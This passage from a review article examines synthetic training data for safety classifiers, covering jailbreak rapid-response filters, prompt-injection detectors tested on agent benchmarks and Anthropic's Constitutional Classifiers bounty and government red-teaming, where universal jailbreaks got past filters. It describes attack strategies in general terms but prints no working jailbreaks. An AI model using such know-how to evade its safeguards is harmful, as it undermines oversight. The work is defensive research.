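Label errors in the original data also caused problems. In a task that sorts website cookies into four privacy categories, 3,707 of about 21,000 training samples had features that also appeared under a different label. None of the generators reliably improved performance, although SMOTE raised the F-score by 2.2%. The generators did little better on malware traffic sent through the anonymity network Tor, where the two classes overlap heavily. Only one, based on a language model, helped reliably.

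### When generated data can correct a bias

Vendors and researchers often claim that synthetic data can make a dataset more representative. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, state precisely what such a claim requires. Let *Q* be the population on which the classifier will work, and let *L*_Q be its error there. Generated data succeed if

$$L_Q(\theta_{\text{augmented}})<L_Q(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

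where the two θs are the models trained with and without them. The paper discusses ordinary performance, but the same definition works if *L*_Q is the error under a stated attack.

To correct a bias systematically, the generator must draw on information about *Q* that the original dataset lacks, which could come from another institution's data, a pretrained model or expert knowledge. A generator fitted only to the original data may still help by smoothing the decision boundary, but it can't add a group that is missing from those data. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which such generators did about as well as repeating or interpolating existing samples, or only modestly better.

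DiffuLT seems to be a counterexample, because it gained more than 12 points without outside data. I think this was possible because of how researchers build long-tailed benchmarks. Each class in the training set, however small, is a fair sample of the same class in the test set. Only the class shares differ, and the researchers know that the test shares are equal. They can use this outside information to decide exactly what to generate. They usually have no such information when a kind of image is missing from the training set. For example, photographs taken in the sun don't show what rain looks like or how often it falls.

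The developer also needs labelled test data that represent *Q*, because an improvement measured on the original kind of data may disappear or reverse when the classifier goes into use. Developers usually try a generator because they lack data from *Q*, so they often lack these test data too. According to Kulynych and colleagues, this problem can be solved when a developer has a few hundred representative examples, which are too few for training but enough for testing.

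A few hundred test images may not be enough to check each group separately. If robust accuracy in a group is around 40%, the margin of error with 100 images is nearly 10 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain as large as the 7.7 points on CIFAR-10-LT. With 1,000 images, the margin is about 3 points.

One of the paper's case studies satisfied both conditions. Ktena and colleagues trained diffusion models on outside medical images, including unlabelled ones from the places where the classifier would be used, and generated images of particular diagnoses in under-represented groups. Ordinary accuracy became more even across groups, and the classifiers did better at new sites. The researchers could measure this because they had labelled images from those sites, which a hospital preparing to use such a classifier may not have.

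## Tests against attacks missing from the training data

Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a filter trained on known attacks nearly always has a biased training set. Collecting newer attacks means waiting for them to happen or paying people to invent them. Generating imitations of known attacks is much cheaper, but it solves the problem only if the imitations also protect against attacks nobody has seen. Kanchi and colleagues found some evidence of such protection with malware, where samples generated from one month's data helped a classifier in some later months. Most of the other evidence concerns text.

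### Imitating human attackers

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used Adversarial NLI, a dataset of attacks collected over three rounds. The attacks target classifiers that decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fool BERT-Large. In the next two, they attacked stronger models that had trained on the earlier attacks. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on the 16,900 attacks from the first round and used the later rounds as stand-ins for future attacks.

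Their generator was T5, a language model similar to BERT-Large in size and ability. They avoided a stronger generator so that any gain would come from the imitation rather than from a better model's knowledge.

The simpler method, Direct Imitation, trains T5 to generate the hypothesis that a crowd worker wrote for a given premise and label. T5 then generates up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise. Many of these don't fit their intended label, which is hard to prevent because they imitate examples chosen for being difficult to label.

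The other method, Imitation + Controlled Exploration (ICE), steers T5 towards the intended label as it writes. A very small classifier reads T5's internal activations and estimates whether the text so far fits the label. For each new piece of text, ICE adjusts T5's parameters in ten small steps to reduce

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term is the small classifier's loss on the intended label. The second keeps the text close to the original attack, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. After each example, T5 returns to its original parameters.

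Such a small classifier can't label unfamiliar adversarial examples, so Sinha and colleagues trained both it and T5 on the round 1 attacks and then generated new text from those same attacks. This risks memorisation, and T5 often reproduced whole phrases, but it also recombined them. One real hypothesis was that Nassau County's population had grown between 2010 and 2016, and another was that the Crystal Mountain Resort was a tourist destination. ICE produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

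### Accuracy on later rounds

The baseline classifier trained on ordinary examples and all round 1 attacks. The other classifiers trained further on generated examples. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Generated examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
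| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct Imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE on ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct Imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE on human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

BERT-Attack swaps words much as TextFooler does. Training on examples from either attack raised accuracy on round 3 by 1 or 2 points but lowered it on the other two rounds by up to 20 points. CT-GAN, a GAN that generates text, did no better. Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 by 7 to 11 points. ICE's lead over Direct Imitation on round 2 is less certain because its result has a standard error of 2.9 points.

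Random guessing among three labels would score 33.3%. The baseline scored lower than that on the later rounds, presumably because the attackers had kept hypotheses that fool similar models. A classifier can therefore raise its score to about 33% just by making its answers less predictable, and ICE on ordinary examples did no better than that. Classifiers trained on imitations of human attacks scored higher, so they must have learned something useful, but they were still wrong more than half the time on both later rounds.

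Sinha and colleagues checked that longer training on the round 1 attacks alone didn't produce the same gain. Training on the generated examples also lowered accuracy on the ordinary examples from which the classifier had first learned the task.

The results were weaker on a similar dataset of hate speech. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Direct Imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round that the generator had imitated. On the two later rounds, ICE raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, with standard errors of about 0.02, while Direct Imitation lowered it slightly. None of the changes on the later rounds is distinguishable from chance.

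People wrote the later attacks in both datasets against other models, years before the classifier was retrained. An attacker would look for weaknesses specific to the retrained classifier, which only new human red-teaming can test.

### How many real attacks the generator needs

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of real attacks used to train the Direct Imitation generator. Each generator produced 10,000 examples for the classifier. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

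| Real attacks used to train the generator | Round 1 (baseline 44.1%) | Round 2 (baseline 32.5%) | Round 3 (baseline 29.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11.1 | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| 200 | −9.9 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| 500 | −7.0 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| 1,024 | −1.4 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| 2,048 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +7.1 |
| 4,096 | −0.8 | +5.3 | +7.7 |
| 8,192 | +0.4 | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| All 16,900 | +4.1 | +6.6 | +10.7 |

With 100 real attacks, all three rounds scored below the baseline. With 200, round 3 matched it and the other two scored lower. With 500, only round 3 beat it, and its score of 32.6% was still no better than guessing. With about 1,000, rounds 2 and 3 beat the baseline by at least 4 points, but round 1 needed about 8,000 to match it.

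About 1,000 attacks, only 6% of the full set, gave roughly 60% of the full gain on each later round. The table has no error margins, though, and the dip on round 2 at 2,048 attacks suggests that chance can move these scores by several points.

In this experiment, only the generator had few attacks to train on. The classifier had already trained on all 16,900, so a score below the baseline means that the generated examples damaged what it had learned from the real ones. The experiment doesn't cover a defender who has collected only 100 attacks in total. That defender would start with a weaker classifier, which poor imitations might harm less.

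### Quality measures that did not predict usefulness

People who generate attacks usually judge them by whether they have the right label, fool the classifier and resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these measures reliably identified the more useful of two generators. They labelled 100 examples from each generator themselves, then measured how often those with the right label fooled the baseline classifier.

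| Method | Correct labels | Attack success rate | Round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct Imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler beat Direct Imitation on both quality measures, yet its examples lowered round 2 accuracy while Direct Imitation's raised it. TextFooler's examples were also closer to the real round 2 attacks by MAUVE, a statistical measure of similarity between two collections of text. High similarity is easy for TextFooler because its small edits leave most of the original sentence intact. With so few methods compared, these measures could still be loosely related to usefulness. ICE, for example, had the most correct labels and gave the best round 2 accuracy.

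It is strange that Direct Imitation helped when only 39% of its labels were correct, which is hardly better than chance with three possible labels. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, wrong labels removed about half the benefit of generated images. Sinha and colleagues call their findings surprising and suggest that repeating phrases in slightly different contexts helps the classifier learn the essence of an attack. They don't test another possibility, that T5 copied the crowd workers' habits, such as typical ways of wording a contradiction. T5 could do this even in examples with the wrong label, and the habits would carry over to later rounds because the workers had the same instructions. In that case, part of the gain might disappear against attackers recruited in some other way.

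### One observed jailbreak per strategy

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that no filter will stop every jailbreak. They propose watching for jailbreaks that succeed and quickly retraining the filter on many examples that a language model generates from each one.

Their benchmark has six attack strategies. Some rewrite a request repeatedly until it works, some hide it inside another task or an encoding, and some spread it over a long conversation. For each strategy, the team prepared one set of attacks for training, another to test the same strategy and a third to test a variant of it, such as a different encoding. The three sets contained different harmful requests. The attacks targeted three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind Llama Guard 2, a filter that checks every prompt before it reaches the model.

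The generator, Llama 3.1 70B, read one successful jailbreak, summarised the strategy and wrote a new prompt applying it to a different harmful request. The team made 1,000 attempts per strategy, then fine-tuned the filter on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

With one observed jailbreak per strategy, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants.

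Much of the effect came from the generated examples. When the filter trained only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated many times, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. All these training sets were the same size, so longer training can't explain the difference. Using a stronger generator helped less than adding generated examples. The attack success rate fell by about 40% from the weakest generator, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, but it didn't fall steadily in between.

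Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning the filter with four other ways of using the same data, including search patterns that block matching text and a simple classifier built on numerical summaries of each prompt. Fine-tuning worked best, especially on the variants. The search patterns did well on the original strategies but much worse when the wording changed.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning increased refusals only slightly, because the team set the filter's threshold so that it would refuse as many training prompts as before. These results may understate the increase in refusals. The retrained filter, probably unlike the original, had seen WildChat prompts in training. WildChat's creators had also removed inappropriate content, so the collection probably contains few of the harmless prompts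 that are hardest to tell from jailbreaks, such as questions about a crime in a novel.

Some of the generated "jailbreaks" were harmless. In one, the generator was supposed to write a request for a weapon but wrote a question about how to build a device that would warn neighbours in an emergency. Such examples teach the filter to block harmless prompts that share an attack's style.

### Why one example was enough here

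One jailbreak per strategy was enough for Peng and colleagues, whereas generators trained on 100 human attacks made Sinha and colleagues' classifier worse. One obvious difference is that Peng and colleagues' generator, Llama 3.1 70B, is roughly 200 times as large as Sinha and colleagues' T5 and learned from far more text. Llama could follow an instruction to write a new jailbreak based on an existing one, while T5 had to learn the whole task from its 100 examples. Most of what Llama added therefore came from outside the defender's data. Similarly, the generator pretrained on ImageNet added far more to TinyImageNet than one trained on TinyImageNet alone. Size seems to matter less beyond a certain point, since even the 8-billion-parameter generator worked fairly well.

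The attacks also differ. A jailbreak strategy keeps the same form when the harmful request changes, so one example can reveal most of what a filter needs to recognise. The search patterns are good evidence for this, because they can only match wording and still cut attack success more than 15-fold on the original strategies after one example of each. Human attacks on Adversarial NLI have no common form, because each depends on how a particular hypothesis relates to a particular premise. One may depend on a date and another on a word with two meanings.

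Jailbreak prompts are also easier to label than Adversarial NLI examples, because a prompt that applies a known jailbreak strategy to a harmful request should nearly always be blocked. In Adversarial NLI, changing one word of a hypothesis can change the right answer.

The tests were not equally hard either. Peng and colleagues' variants modified strategies that the filter had already seen, while the later rounds of Adversarial NLI contained new attacks that people had written against stronger models. The starting points also differed. Sinha and colleagues' baseline had learned from 16,900 real attacks, whereas Peng and colleagues compared their results with a filter that had seen none of the six strategies.

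A fairer comparison would give a modern language model 100 attacks from Adversarial NLI, or test a retrained jailbreak filter on a strategy left out of training. Peng and colleagues don't report the latter test. They also leave open whether attackers who knew how the defence worked could get around it.

### New threats to a working filter

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a similar method in its product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates its filter when an attack gets through. Staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Three large language models then generate about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and the company retrains the filter on these and on samples kept from earlier updates. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 when staff did the work by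 hand.

The paper follows six updates to the filter in detail. Three dealt with new ways of disguising a harmful request, and three with topics the filter had never learned to block. The researchers tested every version of the filter on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on, and reported F-scores on real customer traffic.

| Threat, in order of training | Original filter | After training on the earlier threats | After training on this threat |
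|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 72.7% | – | 96.7% |
| Political misinformation | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Disguise B | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Disguise C | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Training on the earlier threats improved the score on the next one by an average of 7 points. Training on that threat itself then added an average of 36 points. After five updates, including two for other disguises, the filter still handled the last disguise badly until it was trained on generated examples of that disguise.

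The protection extended to other attacks of the same type. The team recreated a published attack for each of the three disguises and kept these attacks out of training. The final filter scored 92% to 97% on them, up from 71% to 82% for the original filter.

The generated harmless samples matter as much as the attacks. The original filter caught nearly all the attacks that used disguise B, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. An update that included generated harmless prompts in that style reduced that share to 1.7%.

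The company faced 15 new threats in the first two months, and the system handled 14 without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little written material online. The three generators wrote that language poorly, so the training data were poor, and two attempts failed.

Someone also has to notice an attack before anyone can generate imitations of it. An alternative system that retrains only when prompts look unusual never retrained in response to the two kinds of misinformation, because those prompts looked like ordinary questions. Its F-score on political misinformation was 18.8%, below that of the original filter. The developers ran all these tests themselves, so the figures would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat the tests on other companies' traffic.

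### A detector that failed on agents

A filter that performs well on familiar attacks can do much worse on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters on prompts from published collections and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All ten filters lost at least 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some had been trained on the published prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or business.

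Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, examined a case where the training data are known. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. An existing detector called Attention Tracker looks for these by measuring how the model divides its attention between the user's instruction and the other material. Attention here is a set of numbers that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. A model computes it in hundreds of separate units called heads, and each head gets a focus score:

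$$\text{focus}=\frac{\text{attention to the instruction}}{\text{attention to the instruction}+\text{attention to the other material}}$$

Attention Tracker averages the focus of selected attention heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. Its developers used examples written by GPT-4 to find heads whose focus falls sharply during an attack, and they said these heads would work on any dataset.

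Kawasaki and Lee measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On a standard set of short prompts, Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 across five language models. On AgentDojo, which tests AI agents that use tools such as banking software, it averaged 0.57. Agents read long, structured outputs from their tools, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

Kawasaki and Lee got no better results when they chose the heads using real examples from three other datasets instead of generated data. AUC on AgentDojo was between 0.53 and 0.62. Training on AgentDojo itself raised it only to 0.62, so the method was also partly responsible for the low scores. They then built a new detector, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives more weight to those that separate attacks from harmless inputs most clearly.

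| Detector | AUC on AgentDojo, trained on GPT-4 examples | AUC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| AttnDA | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Only the combination of a better detector and suitable data worked well. An analysis of one of the models suggests why. In the short prompts, attacks reduced focus on the instruction in nearly every useful attention head, but in AgentDojo they increased it in 42% of the heads. Attention Tracker discards such heads, and the GPT-4 examples did not train AttnDA to recognise them.

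More examples of the same kind from GPT-4 would probably not have helped, because they would still have lacked long tool outputs. A generator asked to produce those might have done better, but Kawasaki and Lee didn't try it. They had only 51 examples from AgentDojo, so the exact scores are uncertain. AttnDA's score of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, still well above 0.62.

### Writing down the risks first

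If imitations stay close to the attacks they copy, one remedy is to start from a written list of risks instead of a collection of attacks. The SingGuard Team at Ant Group did this for filters that protect AI agents in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). The team defined 185 risks and gave the definitions to 74 open language models. For each risk, the models wrote pairs of prompts or responses, one dangerous and one harmless but similar in wording. The models then wrote variations on a selection of the dangerous ones. The team used machine translation to extend the set to 133 languages and two other models to check the labels. The final set had about 935,000 user prompts and 274,000 responses.

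The team tested its filters on prompts from a similar generation process and on prompts adapted from five public collections made by other researchers. These results are for the largest filter, which has 9 billion parameters. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks caught.

| Test prompts | F-score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the team's own process | 96.95% | 95.32% | 98.64% |
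| From other researchers' collections | 91.29% | 85.76% | 97.58% |

The filter still caught nearly all the attacks from outside sources, but it raised many more false alarms. The precision figures understate this increase because attacks made up a larger share of the outside prompts. Those figures and the number of prompts in each test imply a false alarm rate of about 4% on the team's own harmless prompts and about 33% on the outside ones. The outside harmless prompts came from collections of attacks, so they were probably harder to tell from attacks than ordinary requests are. The filter seems to have learned more from a broad list of risks about what attacks look like than about where harmless behaviour ends.

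All ten competing filters had lower F-scores on both tests. But the outside test is easier than protecting a real agent in one respect, because for AgentDojo and two similar collections the team extracted the injected instruction and presented it alone, without the long tool output that had caused Attention Tracker to fail.

Adding more data of the same kind made little difference. The team trained separate filters on the prompts written directly from the risk definitions, on the variations, and on both together, which doubled the data. For the 9-billion-parameter filter, the F-scores on outside prompts were 90.2%, 91.4% and 91.3%, respectively. The team didn't vary the number of generators, so it is unclear whether fewer than 74 would have worked as well.

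JPMorgan's *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) needs no examples of attacks. It starts with a few hundred harmless queries from real users and a written description of what the filter should block. A language model then writes queries that match this description. Because every harmful query is generated and every harmless one is real, the filter might learn to detect the generator's style instead of the harm.

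To reduce this risk, they borrow an idea from GANs. A second language model receives a real query and a generated one, guesses which is real and gives its reasons. A third uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's instructions so that its next queries are harder to tell from real ones. The process changes the instructions without retraining the models. When the researchers also let the second model's instructions change, it drifted into judging whether queries were harmful instead of whether they were real, so they kept its instructions fixed.

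The test data contained only real queries labelled by people. The table compares two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter filter, one trained on Fence's output and the other on queries generated without the feedback loop. Macro F1 is the average of the F-scores for harmful and harmless queries.

| Task | Macro F1 without the loop | Macro F1 with Fence | Accuracy with Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
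| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Off-topic queries | 0.45 | 0.66 | 76% |

On prompt injection, the filter also beat GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model, which scored 0.73 when given written instructions for the task. On off-topic queries, the filter improved greatly, but from a very low starting point. A filter that let every query through would have a macro F1 of 0.44 and an accuracy of 77%, so the version trained without the loop had learned almost nothing. Even Fence's version made slightly more mistakes overall than a filter that blocked nothing would. The off-topic test included only 46 queries that the filter should have blocked.

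## Red-teaming of language-model safeguards trained on generated data

Red-teaming lets people attack the working defence, see what it blocks and try something else, usually for a reward, whereas a collection of attacks such as Adversarial NLI is fixed. The best-documented case is a set of filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, trains largely on generated text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions, which mainly target universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

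### From written rules to training data

The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. It also lists harms outside its subject that the filter should ignore, such as making a fake ID.

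The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Automatic changes add variety by translating the text, paraphrasing it, rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, or combining several of these.
4. The developers add a fixed pool of harmless questions and answers.

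They then fine-tune two language models on the result as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

The output classifier has to judge unfinished text, although each training label *y* describes a whole answer of *T* tokens (pieces of text). Its loss therefore adds up the error after every token:

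$$L=\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\ p(\text{harmful}\mid\text{first } t\text{ tokens})\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and the first term preserves the model's ability to predict text. During training, the developers gradually replace each prediction with the highest so far, because in use, a single high score permanently stops the answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the filter stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases.

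### What rules can and cannot replace

Suppose a constitution has 20 forbidden topics, and the developers know 30 styles of jailbreak and can translate into 10 languages. These 60 items give 6,000 combinations, and the developers don't have to wait for an attacker to try each one. They also need to know only which information is dangerous, which probably changes more slowly than attackers' methods. The rest of the knowledge comes from the language model's own training, so this is another case of a generator supplying external data.

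Each entry missing from the lists removes many examples from the data. If the rules omit one topic, 300 of the 6,000 combinations are lost. If the developers don't know a style of attack, every topic lacks examples of it. The output classifier offers some protection against unfamiliar styles, since a harmful answer may look the same however the attacker phrased the question. If harmless entries are missing, the filter may block legitimate questions.

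Data generated from rules can also contain misleading correlations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea to a filter with public weights and tries to prevent such correlations. It divides its rules into 2,940 subcategories and pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but have a different purpose. Each of its 46 languages appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat an unusual language as a sign of harm. Its developers also warn that freely generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which makes a filter look more accurate than it is. They therefore imitate the style of real text.

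On seven public test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests.

### The amount and variety of generated data

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on different amounts of generated data and compared the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. More data improved the classifiers substantially. In an experiment with a quarter of the full data, using more kinds of automatic change generally helped too.

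Harmless training examples mattered as much as attacks. Adding data generated from the harmless rules raised robustness by over 40%, even though every version also trained on the fixed harmless pool. This makes sense because the developers set the threshold to limit false alarms. If a chemistry homework question scores 0.9, the threshold has to be above 0.9 to let it through, and an attack scoring 0.8 gets through too. Once the classifier learns to give homework a low score, the developers can lower the threshold and catch the attack. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

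Adding more generated data did not always help. The classifier used in the first red-teaming programme improved when the team added training attacks that a language model had invented from descriptions of known jailbreaks. The team left such data out of a later version because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels unreliable. They also warn that poor attack examples can reduce performance, and recommend checking that each generated attack works on a model without safeguards.

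All these comparisons used fixed sets of attacks, so they don't show whether more data would also slow down a person who adapts.

### Two months of paid attacks

For the first programme, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. From usage logs and participants' own reports, the researchers estimated that the attacks took 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which they summarise as over 3,000 hours.

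An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. When the team combined each participant's reports and required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant had got the model to answer six of the questions.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the red-teaming test, so passing means little without the refusal rate.

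Failure to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. If each of the 183 participants worked independently and had a 1.6% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance that all of them failed. Among 10,000 such attackers, about 160 would succeed. Real attackers differ in skill, and the most skilled may not have applied.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reply, in effect, is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs good answers for nearly all of them. In their illustrative model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant, they assume that the attacker gets the first kind for 60% of steps and the second for 40%:

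$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

If the chance of getting each step right falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing a 50-step process falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). For a five-step process, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The argument depends on how many steps the attacker needs help with, and it assumes that an error at any step makes the whole process fail. Willison's objection is stronger when the attacker already knows most of the process.

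The closest thing to a control was a replay of a tenth of the participants' prompts on models with different protections. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The replay isolates the effect of the classifiers on those prompts, but the participants had written them to get past the classifiers and would presumably have asked an unguarded model more directly.

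### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with more generated data, more kinds of automatic changes to that data and a longer list of harmless topics. With rules on chemical weapons only, the system refused over 95% of a set of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. The set included combinations of styles missing from the training data and some attacks designed to beat such classifiers. The team had set the thresholds using its attack data, which may have slightly inflated the refusal rate.

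In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. This figure isn't directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the new rules covered a narrower subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

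The refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. Of 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would otherwise have answered. They blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in an easier exam set. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the problem may be partly due to small classifiers' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

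### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that the company called borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

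Participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak in less than a week, exposing a weakness that the automated tests had missed. In those tests, no single style of attack had worked on every question, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. The earlier programme had run longer without anyone finding one, but it tested a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic.

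The challenge also tested the grader, which refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes.

Anthropic argues that real attackers would have a harder time. The participants could check their answers with the grader, whereas a criminal would have to test instructions by following them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have retrained them after a successful attack, for instance on examples generated from that attack. However, a real attacker may have far more than a week and no reason to report a success.

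### Attackers with inside knowledge

Government teams in the United States and Britain had much better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their work on several versions of the classifiers. The teams saw internal documents and the classifiers' scores, and could develop an attack on an unprotected model before trying it on a protected one. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually, but one led it to redesign the whole system.

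These successes show that a bounty programme can miss attacks that experts with more information will find, but they don't mean that an ordinary criminal could do the same. Jailbreaks that get past the filter can also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the redesigned system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks that had worked on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Other jailbreaks might reduce accuracy less.

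### Constitutional Classifiers++

The old input and output classifiers each processed only part of a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations.

In the final system, a linear probe does that first check. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

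The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
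| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the final system is better than the two-stage one is even weaker.

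The two-stage system also shows the risk of relying on bounties. No participant found a jailbreak that got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since the team's rebuilt version of the old system already refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% was also an increase in the refusal rate, measured on 5,000 conversations with narrower rules, so it isn't quite comparable to the 0.05%.

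### Generated data or better architecture?

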